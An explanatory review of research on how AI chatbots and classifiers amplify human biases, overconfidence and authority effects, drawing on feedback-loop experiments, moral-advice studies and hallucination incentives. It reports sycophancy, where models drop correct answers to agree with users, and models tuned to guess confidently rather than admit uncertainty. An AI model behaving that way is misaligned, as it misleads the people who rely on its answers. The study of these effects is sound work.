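# How AI systems amplify human biases and authority effects in public information

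## What does it mean for AI to amplify a bias or an authority effect?

Artificial intelligence (AI) amplifies a human bias when it makes a systematic error in judgement larger than it would otherwise have been. Researchers also look for increases in people's confidence and in their readiness to believe a claim because of who endorses it. Most of the current concern is about language models, the programs behind products like ChatGPT, which more than a billion people use to look things up, draft text and check what others tell them. These programs learn from human writing, including its mistakes, but they also give many people better answers than those people would have found alone. Researchers therefore have to measure whether AI makes public judgement worse, and their results depend heavily on what they compare the AI with.

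### Language models and where people meet them

A language model calculates how likely each word is to come next in a stretch of text. (Strictly, it works on "tokens", which are words or pieces of words.) To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Developers build such a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they run it over an enormous collection of web pages, books, forum posts and computer code, and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. This procedure doesn't separate true sentences from false ones, so if most of the writing on a topic repeats a misconception, the misconception is a likely continuation.

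The second stage relies on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. They also use automated graders and tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Tuning turns a text predictor into something that answers the question, usually politely and to the point. It also makes the model reflect the raters' preferences, so if raters favor answers that sound confident or agree with them, regardless of accuracy, the model will produce more of those answers. Many products also search the web, so errors in the pages they find can get into the answer.

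Chatbots are the most familiar place to encounter this amplification. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The number of distinct people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. According to the footnote, OpenAI counted logged-out visitors by browser cookie, so one person with two devices could count twice. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

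Search summaries reach even more people, including those who didn't ask for them. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews, the generated paragraphs that appear with ordinary search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. AI Mode, a conversational form of search, had over 1 billion. Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had combined the two into a single search experience by July.

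On the social platform X, users tag the AI assistant Grok beneath a post to ask whether the post is true. Renault and colleagues (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. In a sample of 169,137 posts that called on Grok for any purpose, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found that 76.8% of the users had done so only once. Use of writing assistants is the hardest to count, because they are built into email programs and word processors and readers often don't know that a model helped. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, found that about 23% of British chatbot users reported using chatbots for writing or translation.

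Only a minority of people use chatbots for news or political research, though enough do to matter in a close vote. In the international survey reported in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that 32% of chatbot users, and 13% of eligible voters, used a chatbot to research political matters before the British general election of 2024. A third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable, so they are relying on chatbots to judge whom to believe as well as to find facts.

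### Errors, confidence and deference

A bias is a systematic error in judgement, one that leans in the same direction on average. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measures it as the share of cases in which a person gives a certain answer, minus the share in which that answer is right. If half the pictures in a set show mostly sad faces and someone calls 70% of the pictures sad, that person's bias is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Mistakes that fall equally on both sides cancel out and count as noise. A political slant, which is what "bias" often means in everyday speech, is an error in this sense only where there is a correct answer.

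Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the share of answers that are correct. A student who claims to be 90% sure of each answer in a quiz and gets 70% of them right is overconfident by 20 points. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy at every level of confidence. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. Someone can have an average overconfidence of zero and still be poorly calibrated, for example if they are 90% sure on questions where half their answers are right, and 50% sure on equally many questions where 90% are right. Judgement suspension is declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", when the person or model lacks the knowledge. A system that never suspends judgement has to guess in those cases.

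An authority effect is a change in belief or answer caused by who is said to endorse a claim, when the evidence stays the same. For example, a reader may believe a paragraph about vitamins more readily when a professor's name appears above it. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles attributed to trusted or distrusted sources. More students changed their minds when they trusted the source, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are better known. In the first one he published, 26 of 40 men kept giving what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest voltage while an experimenter told them to continue. Milgram measured compliance with orders, not belief, so Hovland and Weiss's study is a closer precedent for research on AI answers. An authority effect isn't necessarily a mistake,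 because professors of nutrition do know more about vitamins than most people, and their agreement is some evidence.

Automation bias, by contrast, is an error by definition. It is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, as when a driver obeys the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. The idea comes from aviation and control rooms. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better on the monitoring part. Those with it missed events the aid failed to flag, and followed its recommendations even when instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it. A chatbot may trigger both habits, since it is a machine whose answers read like an expert's.

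Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. A chatbot that drops a correct answer because the user typed "I don't think that's right" is being sycophantic. Here the system defers to the person, rather than the other way around.

### Larger than what?

A claim of amplification is a comparison, so it is incomplete without a baseline. Suppose a town asks its residents which of 100 food additives are harmful in the amounts people eat, and 50 of them are. Bias is then the number listed as harmful minus 50. A chatbot's training data treats 60 of the additives as harmful, and the chatbot lists 64. On average, residents who answer from memory list 70, those who consult the chatbot first list 66, those who use a search engine list 72, and those who talk to a pharmacist list 58.

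| Baseline | Bias at the baseline | Bias with the chatbot | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | +10 | +14 (the chatbot's own list) | Amplified |
| No advice | +20 | +16 (its users' lists) | Reduced |
| Search engine | +22 | +16 (its users' lists) | Reduced |
| Pharmacist | +8 | +16 (its users' lists) | Doubled |

The same figures support both the claim that the chatbot exaggerates the public's fear of additives and the claim that it calms that fear. The training-data baseline is the right one for an engineer who wants to know what the training did, but it doesn't directly show whether the town is better off. That depends on what the chatbot replaces. It is an improvement for residents who would otherwise have used a search engine and a loss for those who would have walked to the pharmacy, so the average effect on the town depends on how many residents are in each group.

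Luettgau and colleagues ran a trial with two of these baselines. They had 1,147 British residents rate true and false statements on four political topics, research two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rate all the statements again. Compared with the topics people didn't research, research widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones by an estimated 0.26 on the scale of the study's statistical model (interval 0.19 to 0.32). Chatbots widened it by only 0.02 more than search engines did (interval −0.09 to 0.13). So chatbots informed people about as well as search did, though a small difference in either direction remains possible. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and the interval extends past that range on both sides.

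A suitable control group can also isolate AI's effect in experiments on bias itself. Glickman and Sharot could attribute an increase in bias to AI because participants who learned from people instead did not become more biased. They add that people's judgement improves when the AI is accurate.

Reflecting a bias and spreading one can both look like amplification. A model that treats 60 additives as harmful because its training data does so is reflecting a bias, since the error is no larger than it was in the data. A model spreads a bias when it brings the same error to more people. If ten times as many people read the chatbot's list as ever read the old websites, more people in the town are mistaken, but none of them need be more mistaken than the websites' readers were. This may well do more harm than many cases of true amplification, but the remedy is to correct the list rather than change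 the training method.

In deliberate persuasion, somebody chooses which position to promote. Luettgau and colleagues separated this from sycophancy in further trials by giving GPT-4o different hidden instructions. Under one set, the model was to support whatever the participant already believed. Under the other, it was to argue for a randomly chosen side, which matched the participant's view half the time. When the sides matched, the two kinds of conversation would have looked nearly the same to an onlooker, but the user determined the model's position in one and the operator determined it in the other. Amplification can happen without any such instruction, even when everyone involved wants an accurate answer.

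### Inside the model, in the reader, in the public

An error can grow at three points between human writing and public opinion. One is inside the model, when the output is more biased than the training data or sounds more certain than its accuracy warrants. Models may also show source deference, a tendency to adopt a claim because the text attributes it to an expert or a verified source. Researchers can study all of this without human readers, by putting thousands of questions to the model and scoring the answers. These tests can show what people might read, but not whether they would believe it.

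A biased model does more damage the more its readers trust it, so even a mildly biased one can do a lot of damage to readers who take every answer as settled. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. A survey like this cannot show whether people use chatbots because they trust them or come to trust them through use. Some users also click through to the sources. Across 27 countries, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and about 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. If the self-reports are right, that is a little under half of the people who use chatbots for news, and they were more likely than users of search or social media to say they clicked to verify the news. To measure amplification in readers, an experimenter has to compare their beliefs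 before and after they use the AI, or with and without it.

The last place is the public that shares the answers, where the effect can't be inferred from the effect on the average reader. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question of fact, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority will almost never be wrong, because at least 51 of them would have to be wrong at once. Now suppose they all follow the advice of the same chatbot, which is wrong 20% of the time. Each person is now more accurate, but the majority is wrong 20% of the time. Statisticians call such shared mistakes correlated errors. A shared source also affects how much people disagree. If people who overrate a danger and people who underrate it both adopt the chatbot's figure, their views converge, whether or not the figure is correct. Their views may diverge if the chatbot instead agrees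 with whichever side is asking.

Answers also change as they travel through the public information environment, the search engines, news, social platforms, official sites and AI assistants that people learn from. Grok replies in public threads, where people who never asked the question can read its answer. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined such replies from January and February 2026 and found that only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence. Someone who shares one of those verdicts can offer little support for it except that Grok said so. Citing Bobek and colleagues, Wack and Warren note that many of the replies reach only small audiences, so a typical reply probably has little direct effect. A reply can have a larger effect when people copy it into other threads, articles and web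 pages, where a later model may find it and use it as evidence.

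## How does a small human bias grow inside a model and return to its users?

A model can learn a slight bias from people's answers, make it several times larger and pass it on to people who didn't have it before. Glickman and Sharot created this process in laboratory experiments with 1,401 participants in total, and measured the bias at each step. Their network classified pictures and didn't generate text, so the result may not apply to chatbots. In tests on language models, researchers have found some biases that are larger than the human ones, some that are smaller, and some that appear or disappear depending on how the question is worded.

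### Sad faces

Fifty people looked at arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Each face was a blend, on a 50-step scale, of a sad and a happy photograph of the same person, so every array had a correct answer. The researchers paired each array with a mirror version that replaced every sad face with an equally happy one, so exactly half the arrays were more sad. The participants called 53% of them sad, a bias of 3 percentage points. More than half of that bias came from the first quarter of the session, when they called 57% sad.

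Glickman and Sharot then trained a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to classify images from labelled examples, on those 5,000 arrays and the participants' answers. It classified 65% of a new, balanced set of arrays as sad. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, its bias was only 1 point, so the larger bias came from the human labels, not the network's design.

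Next, 50 new people judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them sad. They then judged 300 more. For each one they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and decided whether to switch. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. More importantly, their first answers now called 56% of the arrays sad on average, rising from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They gave those answers before seeing the network's, so they couldn't have been copying its answer on each array and had instead learned its bias toward sad.

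The researchers repeated the whole chain with people instead of the network. Fifty participants studied other people's answers to 100 arrays, then judged new arrays and called 54.8% sad, which was not significantly different from the original 53%. People who saw those answers did not become more biased. But the answers were less biased than the network's, and participants also knew that they came from a person, so either difference could explain the result. To separate the two, Glickman and Sharot lied to two further groups about where the answers came from.

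| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when it disagreed | Rise in "sad" answers over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | A person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 11% | 0.9 points (no clear change) |

The label had a very large effect on switching. When people thought a machine had produced the human answers, they switched to them about as often as to the network's. The bias they learned depended on both the answers and the label. So some of the growth in bias comes from how people treat AI, and would remain even if the AI were no more biased than a person.

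### Moving dots and financial managers

People can learn accuracy from an algorithm in the same way. In a second experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving right. They worked with three simple algorithms and again gave their own estimate first. One algorithm was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made errors as large as the biased algorithm's, but in both directions, so they cancelled out.

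People's estimates ran 2.7 points too high with the biased algorithm and 0.6 points too high when they worked alone. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm, and their bias averaged 5 points and grew from block to block. The algorithm with cancelling errors produced no bias. People's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 with the accurate algorithm, and a follow-up found a larger improvement of 3.6 points.

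By Glickman and Sharot's measure, the biased algorithm changed people's judgement as much as the accurate one did, but people reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. The biased algorithm had no clear effect on the average size of their errors, so an institution that checked only its staff's average error would have missed the change in their judgement.

The third experiment used a commercial product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for headshots of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed White men, though men of all races hold only 44% of those jobs in the United States. Participants saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time at first, and 38% after several brief looks at the generated pictures. In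 a control group that looked at fractals instead, the share fell from 28% to 27%.

This is the most realistic of the three experiments and the hardest to interpret as a bias because, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody can say exactly how often the White man should have been the choice. They didn't test how long the effect lasts in any of the experiments.

### Why noise makes a small lean large

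The network increased a 3-point bias to 15 points. Glickman and Sharot suspected that it was using the bias to improve its predictions, and that this would help most when the labels were noisy (inconsistent from one picture to the next). To test this, they trained the network on four sets of labels.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias of the network | Accuracy of the network |
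|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 point | 96% |
| Correct answers, 3% of them switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points | 94% |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points | 66% |
| Random answers, 53% of them "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points | 50% |

The last row is the easiest to explain. If the labels are random, nothing in a picture helps to predict its label. Suppose the network answers "sad" for a share *q* of the arrays. It then matches the label with probability

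0.53*q* + 0.47(1 − *q*) = 0.47 + 0.06*q*.

The expected share of labels matched grows with *q*, the proportion of the time the network answers "sad", so the best policy is to always answer "sad" (*q* = 1). This matches 53% of the labels, while reproducing the human bias by answering "sad" 53% of the time would match only 50.2%. Training that rewards matches therefore pushes the network to always answer "sad", which increases the bias from 3 to 50 percentage points above an even split.

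Real labels are partly informative, so the bias grows less. Imagine 100 arrays, of which 70 are clear (35 sad and 35 happy) and everyone labels those correctly. The other 30 are ambiguous, and people label 18 of them (60%) as sad, which makes 53 "sad" labels in all. A network that learns this pattern labels the clear arrays correctly and answers "sad" for all 30 ambiguous ones, because "sad" is the more likely label for each, so its total is 65. I chose these numbers to match the experiment's totals. The participants' real answers were much noisier, but the same principle applies.

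The bias grows when the network turns a probability into a one-word answer. If it had answered "60% likely to be sad" for each unclear array, it would have passed on the human bias at its original size. Answering only "sad" leaves out the 60%, which also makes the answer sound more certain than it should.

Always choosing the likelier answer also has the benefit of removing random mistakes. The network was right about 66% of the arrays, compared with about 63% for the people whose answers it learned from, so it was slightly more accurate than they were but five times as biased.

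### The same arithmetic in generated text

Language models have a setting, called temperature, that controls how strongly the program favors likely words. The program raises each word's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a question has two possible one-word answers, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so the first answer comes up with probability

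0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 0.69.

| Temperature | How often the 60% answer appears |
|---|---|
| 2 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| Close to 0 | Almost always |

If 60% of the writing on a topic contains a misconception and the model has learned that proportion exactly, sampling at a low temperature will still make the misconception more common in its answers than in the writing. The same setting makes the model more accurate when the majority view is correct. Sampling at a temperature of 1 does not change the proportion.

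This is only an analogue of the face experiment. Real answers contain many words, the setting affects each of them, and tuning has already changed the probabilities before anyone asks a question. The arithmetic shows that a language model can amplify a bias without any new source of error. Researchers have to give chatbots and people the same questions to find out whether chatbots are more biased.

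### Moral advice and the word "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) examines omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm that comes from doing nothing over harm that comes from acting. In the first study, 285 people from a representative American sample and several language models answered 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). Thirteen of the dilemmas were moral, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether a household should save water in a drought.

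The models favored inaction in the moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. They were also more altruistic than people on the other nine questions. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, the models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing and about half the time when it meant acting. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

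A strong omission bias could be a defensible moral view, since many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The researchers' other main finding does not depend on that moral question. In a second study, with 474 people, they worded the same choice in two ways, so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to the other. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both. Someone who asks whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, and then whether to stay in the meeting, may be told "no" both times, and at least one of those answers must be bad advice.

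A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and again found both biases in the models. The gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models, according to 404 Media. The omission bias is therefore a human bias that the models enlarged, while the lean towards "no" comes mostly from the models themselves.

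The noise mechanism doesn't seem to explain either bias. In the last study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 with and without tuning. The ordinary chatbot version had strong biases, Dolan reports, but the pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. If the biases had come straight from human writing, the pretrained version should have had them too. They more likely came from tuning. Raters who see one answer at a time can't notice that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question. The comparison covers only one family of models, so extending this explanation to GPT-4o or Claude is an inference.

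### Existing policies and new ones

A chatbot that favors inaction should also favor keeping existing policies. In October 2026, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović published a test of this status quo bias in climate-related advice. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of questions from the test. A political staffer asks whether to require wind turbines to pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

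The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented each version to six chatbots, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, and collected 28,800 answers. Another AI model sorted the answers, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. The chatbots recommended going ahead with about 70% of the existing plans and 34% of the new ones. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

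The rest of the study's results were less clear. The full study covered 11 models and nearly 55,000 prompts, including questions about cars, recipes and home heating. Recipes and heating showed no strong sign of the bias. For cars, the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) compares the chatbots' advice with what people buy. The chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them, so by that measure the chatbots are more conservative than the public.

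People also have a status quo bias about policy. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) reports an experiment in which a large, nationally representative sample in Ireland rated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Participants rated the layout lower when they were told it was planned than when they were told it already existed. This effect was stronger than that of being a cyclist or a regular driver. But the Irish participants gave ratings, while the chatbots gave recommendations on different policies, so the two studies can't show whether the chatbots' status quo bias is larger than people's.

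Some of the lean may also be reasonable, since an existing policy has usually survived some scrutiny and repealing it has costs. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) removed both considerations by giving models everyday decisions and telling them that chance had determined the current option and that switching would cost nothing. None of the tests on recent models confirmed a status quo effect, and several of the average effects were small. This result fits the idea that models treat "already in place" as evidence in favor of a plan, but doesn't prove it, because Jhang asked for the probability that an option was better, while Wynes and colleagues asked for policy advice.

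Earlier results also conflict. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 models in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2025). Jhang reports that those models preferred change on average, while John Horton and colleagues, using different prompts, found a preference for the status quo. These results don't support a general claim that language models resist change.

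### Are the biases getting worse?

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that models enlarge human biases, that these biases often grow from one generation of models to the next, and that users then pick them up. The paper is a commentary and reports no experiment of its own. Mahzarin Banaji is a psychologist who helped establish the study of implicit bias, the associations people hold without endorsing them.

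The commentary is most convincing on social bias. It cites work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. Several widely used models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to low-status jobs and to convict them of crimes. When asked directly about African Americans, the same models responded positively. Tuning had changed what the models said about race without removing the bias from their decisions, so testing only their stated opinions will miss it.

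For errors of reasoning, good evidence points in the other direction. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) put classic psychology questions to four families of models. Ten questions concerned beliefs, such as how to estimate a probability, and had correct answers. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, with larger models less biased. Jhang cites a 2026 study of conjunction errors, in which someone rates two things together as more likely than one of them alone. GPT-5 made this error in 18.8% of judgements, and people made it in 58.5%.

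Preferences followed the opposite pattern in Bini and colleagues' tests, with larger and newer models giving more human-like answers. In one question, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a further $500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. In another, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are identical, yet most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four.

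The researchers suspect that training on human ratings makes the models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power help them with questions of fact. They didn't test this, but it is consistent with what Cheung and colleagues found in Llama. It would also explain why the commentary and the reasoning tests conflict. More data and computing power help when there is a correct answer to learn, but they may do little to reduce a bias that raters overlook or even like. The models in these comparisons are old, so the trend matters more than the scores.

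### Asking in a different way

Prompts that warn a model against a particular bias work for some biases and backfire for others. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Without them, the models picked the first option on multiple-choice opinion questions about 78% of the time, compared with the 37% expected by chance. The warnings greatly reduced this bias, but they lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on judgement problems, such as estimating a number after seeing an irrelevant one.

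*The Bias is in the Details* found that more specific prompts reduced bias by up to 14.9%. Bini and colleagues got a modest improvement by telling models to think of themselves as rational investors, but the improvement disappeared when they added further useful information to that instruction.

Another method, borrowed from people, is to average several guesses at a quantity. People often do better this way than with a single guess. Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates and compared their weighted average with a direct answer. The main study, from autumn 2026, used six set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

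The results were mixed. In one test, the prompt revealed that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the error of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 10.7 points and reduced that of Sonnet 5.5 by 4.2 points. The increase for gpt-oss-120b was the only result from the 45 planned tests that clearly exceeded the size Jhang had set in advance as large enough to matter.

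Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, was just as inconsistent. On Jhang's scale, 0 means the number has no effect and 1 means the estimate moves fully with it. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 0.95 when it answered directly, even though the prompt said the numbers came from an unrelated random-number generator. Asking for five estimates lowered its score to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. The models were already close to perfect on structured probability problems, so averaging had little to correct and sometimes made the answers worse.

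Small changes in format can also make the tests unreliable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral views of language models do not hold up. This criticism applies less to Cheung and colleagues, because they varied the wording on purpose and measured its effect.

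How much a model leans towards one side also depends on the type of request. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models. When the prompt asked for an argument, all six argued either side with almost no lean. When the prompt presented a user who faced the decision and wanted advice, all six leaned towards one side, by very different amounts. Most of these questions have no correct answer, so the lean isn't strictly a bias, but an auditor who only asked the models to argue both sides would have judged them neutral.

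A lower bias score isn't always an improvement. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that many human biases are shortcuts that usually work, and that developers should judge each one by its results. In the University of Waterloo's account, Wynes makes a similar point about preferring the status quo, which may be very good in medical advice, where the existing treatment is the proven one, and bad in climate policy.

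### Back to the users

Evidence is scarcest for the step where a language model's bias reaches people. Maier told Dolan that the omission study examined only the advice, not how users react to it. Nobody yet knows whether people who consult a chatbot about a moral choice become more inclined to do nothing.

Two results suggest that some biases do reach users. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found that chatbots slanted product reviews positively when summarizing them. People were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading the summary than after reading the original review, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* This process differs from the one in the face experiment because the shoppers were judging a product from slanted information about it and needn't have learned a general bias.

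In hiring experiments by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, which Marin-Llobet and colleagues summarize, participants who worked with a moderately biased system followed its racial preferences almost exactly. They resisted only when the bias was extreme and obvious. A moderate bias may therefore do more damage than a severe one if nobody notices it.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues then argue that these decisions flow back into training data, so that each new model is more biased than the last. That is possible, but Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second network on the answers of the people whom the first had biased. It would have started from labels that were 56% "sad" instead of 53%, and the noise mechanism could have enlarged the lean again. There was also a tendency in the other direction, since both the original participants and the later ones began with a slight lean towards "sad" that shrank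 or vanished after the first block of trials, while they were still working alone.

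## Why do models sound surer than they should, and does the confidence spread?

Like the network in the face experiment, a chatbot can leave its uncertainty out of its answer, so a guess may read as fluently as a well-established fact. Training adds to the problem because the usual tests reward guessing and human raters mark down answers that admit doubt. Readers adopt some of this unwarranted confidence. How much of it they encounter depends on the product, because the leading models now differ greatly in how often they guess.

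To measure overconfidence, researchers need a number for how sure the model is. They can ask for a percentage, which gives its stated confidence. If they have access to the model's workings, they can instead read off the probability it gave to its chosen answer, its internal confidence. For *n* answers, let *pᵢ* be the confidence in answer *i*, and let *cᵢ* be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

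overconfidence = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *cᵢ*).

Errors in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so many studies also report a calibration error. This is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, whether positive or negative, across groups of answers with similar confidence. Someone whose confidence is 40 points too high on half the questions and 40 points too low on the rest has an overconfidence of zero but a calibration error of 40 points.

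### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A model can learn spelling from examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from everyone else's, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things you have seen exactly once is a good estimate of how much you haven't seen at all.

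A model like this can still be well calibrated. If it has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, it gives each date about 0.3%, which matches that date's chance of being correct. But when it answers, it has to print one date, and the answer doesn't show the 0.3%. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart that OpenAI published with GPT-4, showing that the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. After reinforcement learning, part of the tuning stage, they matched much less closely.

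A model doesn't have to guess. A system that used only a table of stored answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never make anything up. Tuning should teach a language model to give the same reply when it lacks the answer, but Kalai and colleagues think it often fails because of how the field grades its tests.

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly. The usual test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing then earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so the model should guess however small *p* is. Now let the test subtract *k* points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

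*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *k*) − *k*,

which is above zero only when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (*k*) | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| ¼ | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer on five-option questions, so a blind guess earned nothing on average.

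A model taking a 100-question test might know 60 answers and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it gets about 70 right and 30 wrong, whereas leaving those questions blank gets it 60 right and none wrong. Guessing therefore scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, but if each one loses a point, the guesser's score falls to about 40, below the 60 for abstaining. A developer who picks the version with the higher score will choose the guesser when there is no penalty, even though it gives about 30 false answers that the other version doesn't.

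Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but probably less than for a fair answer with an invented detail in it. They don't think that another specialist test for made-up facts would help much while developers compete on the main ones. Instead, they want the main tests to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and to charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, which is the same rule solved for the penalty. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

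The arithmetic is correct, but Kalai and colleagues infer from incentives that it explains how real models behave. They didn't train two copies of a model under different scoring rules to see whether one guessed more. Their argument also does more to explain why a model answers at all than why its answer sounds certain. On a test of birthdays, "probably 15 June" and "15 June" earn the same mark if the grader looks only at the date, so something other than the scoring must be removing the "probably".

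### Raters who dislike hedging

Models most likely sound surer than they should because they are tuned on human ratings. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined a reward model, the program that stands in for human raters during tuning. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with a strengthener, such as "I'm certain that", and −1.86 for statements with a hedge.

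Human raters also marked down expressions of doubt. They didn't reward emphatic certainty, since the answers they preferred contained no more strengtheners than the ones they rejected. Yet models tuned on such ratings used more strengtheners than hedges, while models without that tuning used more hedges.

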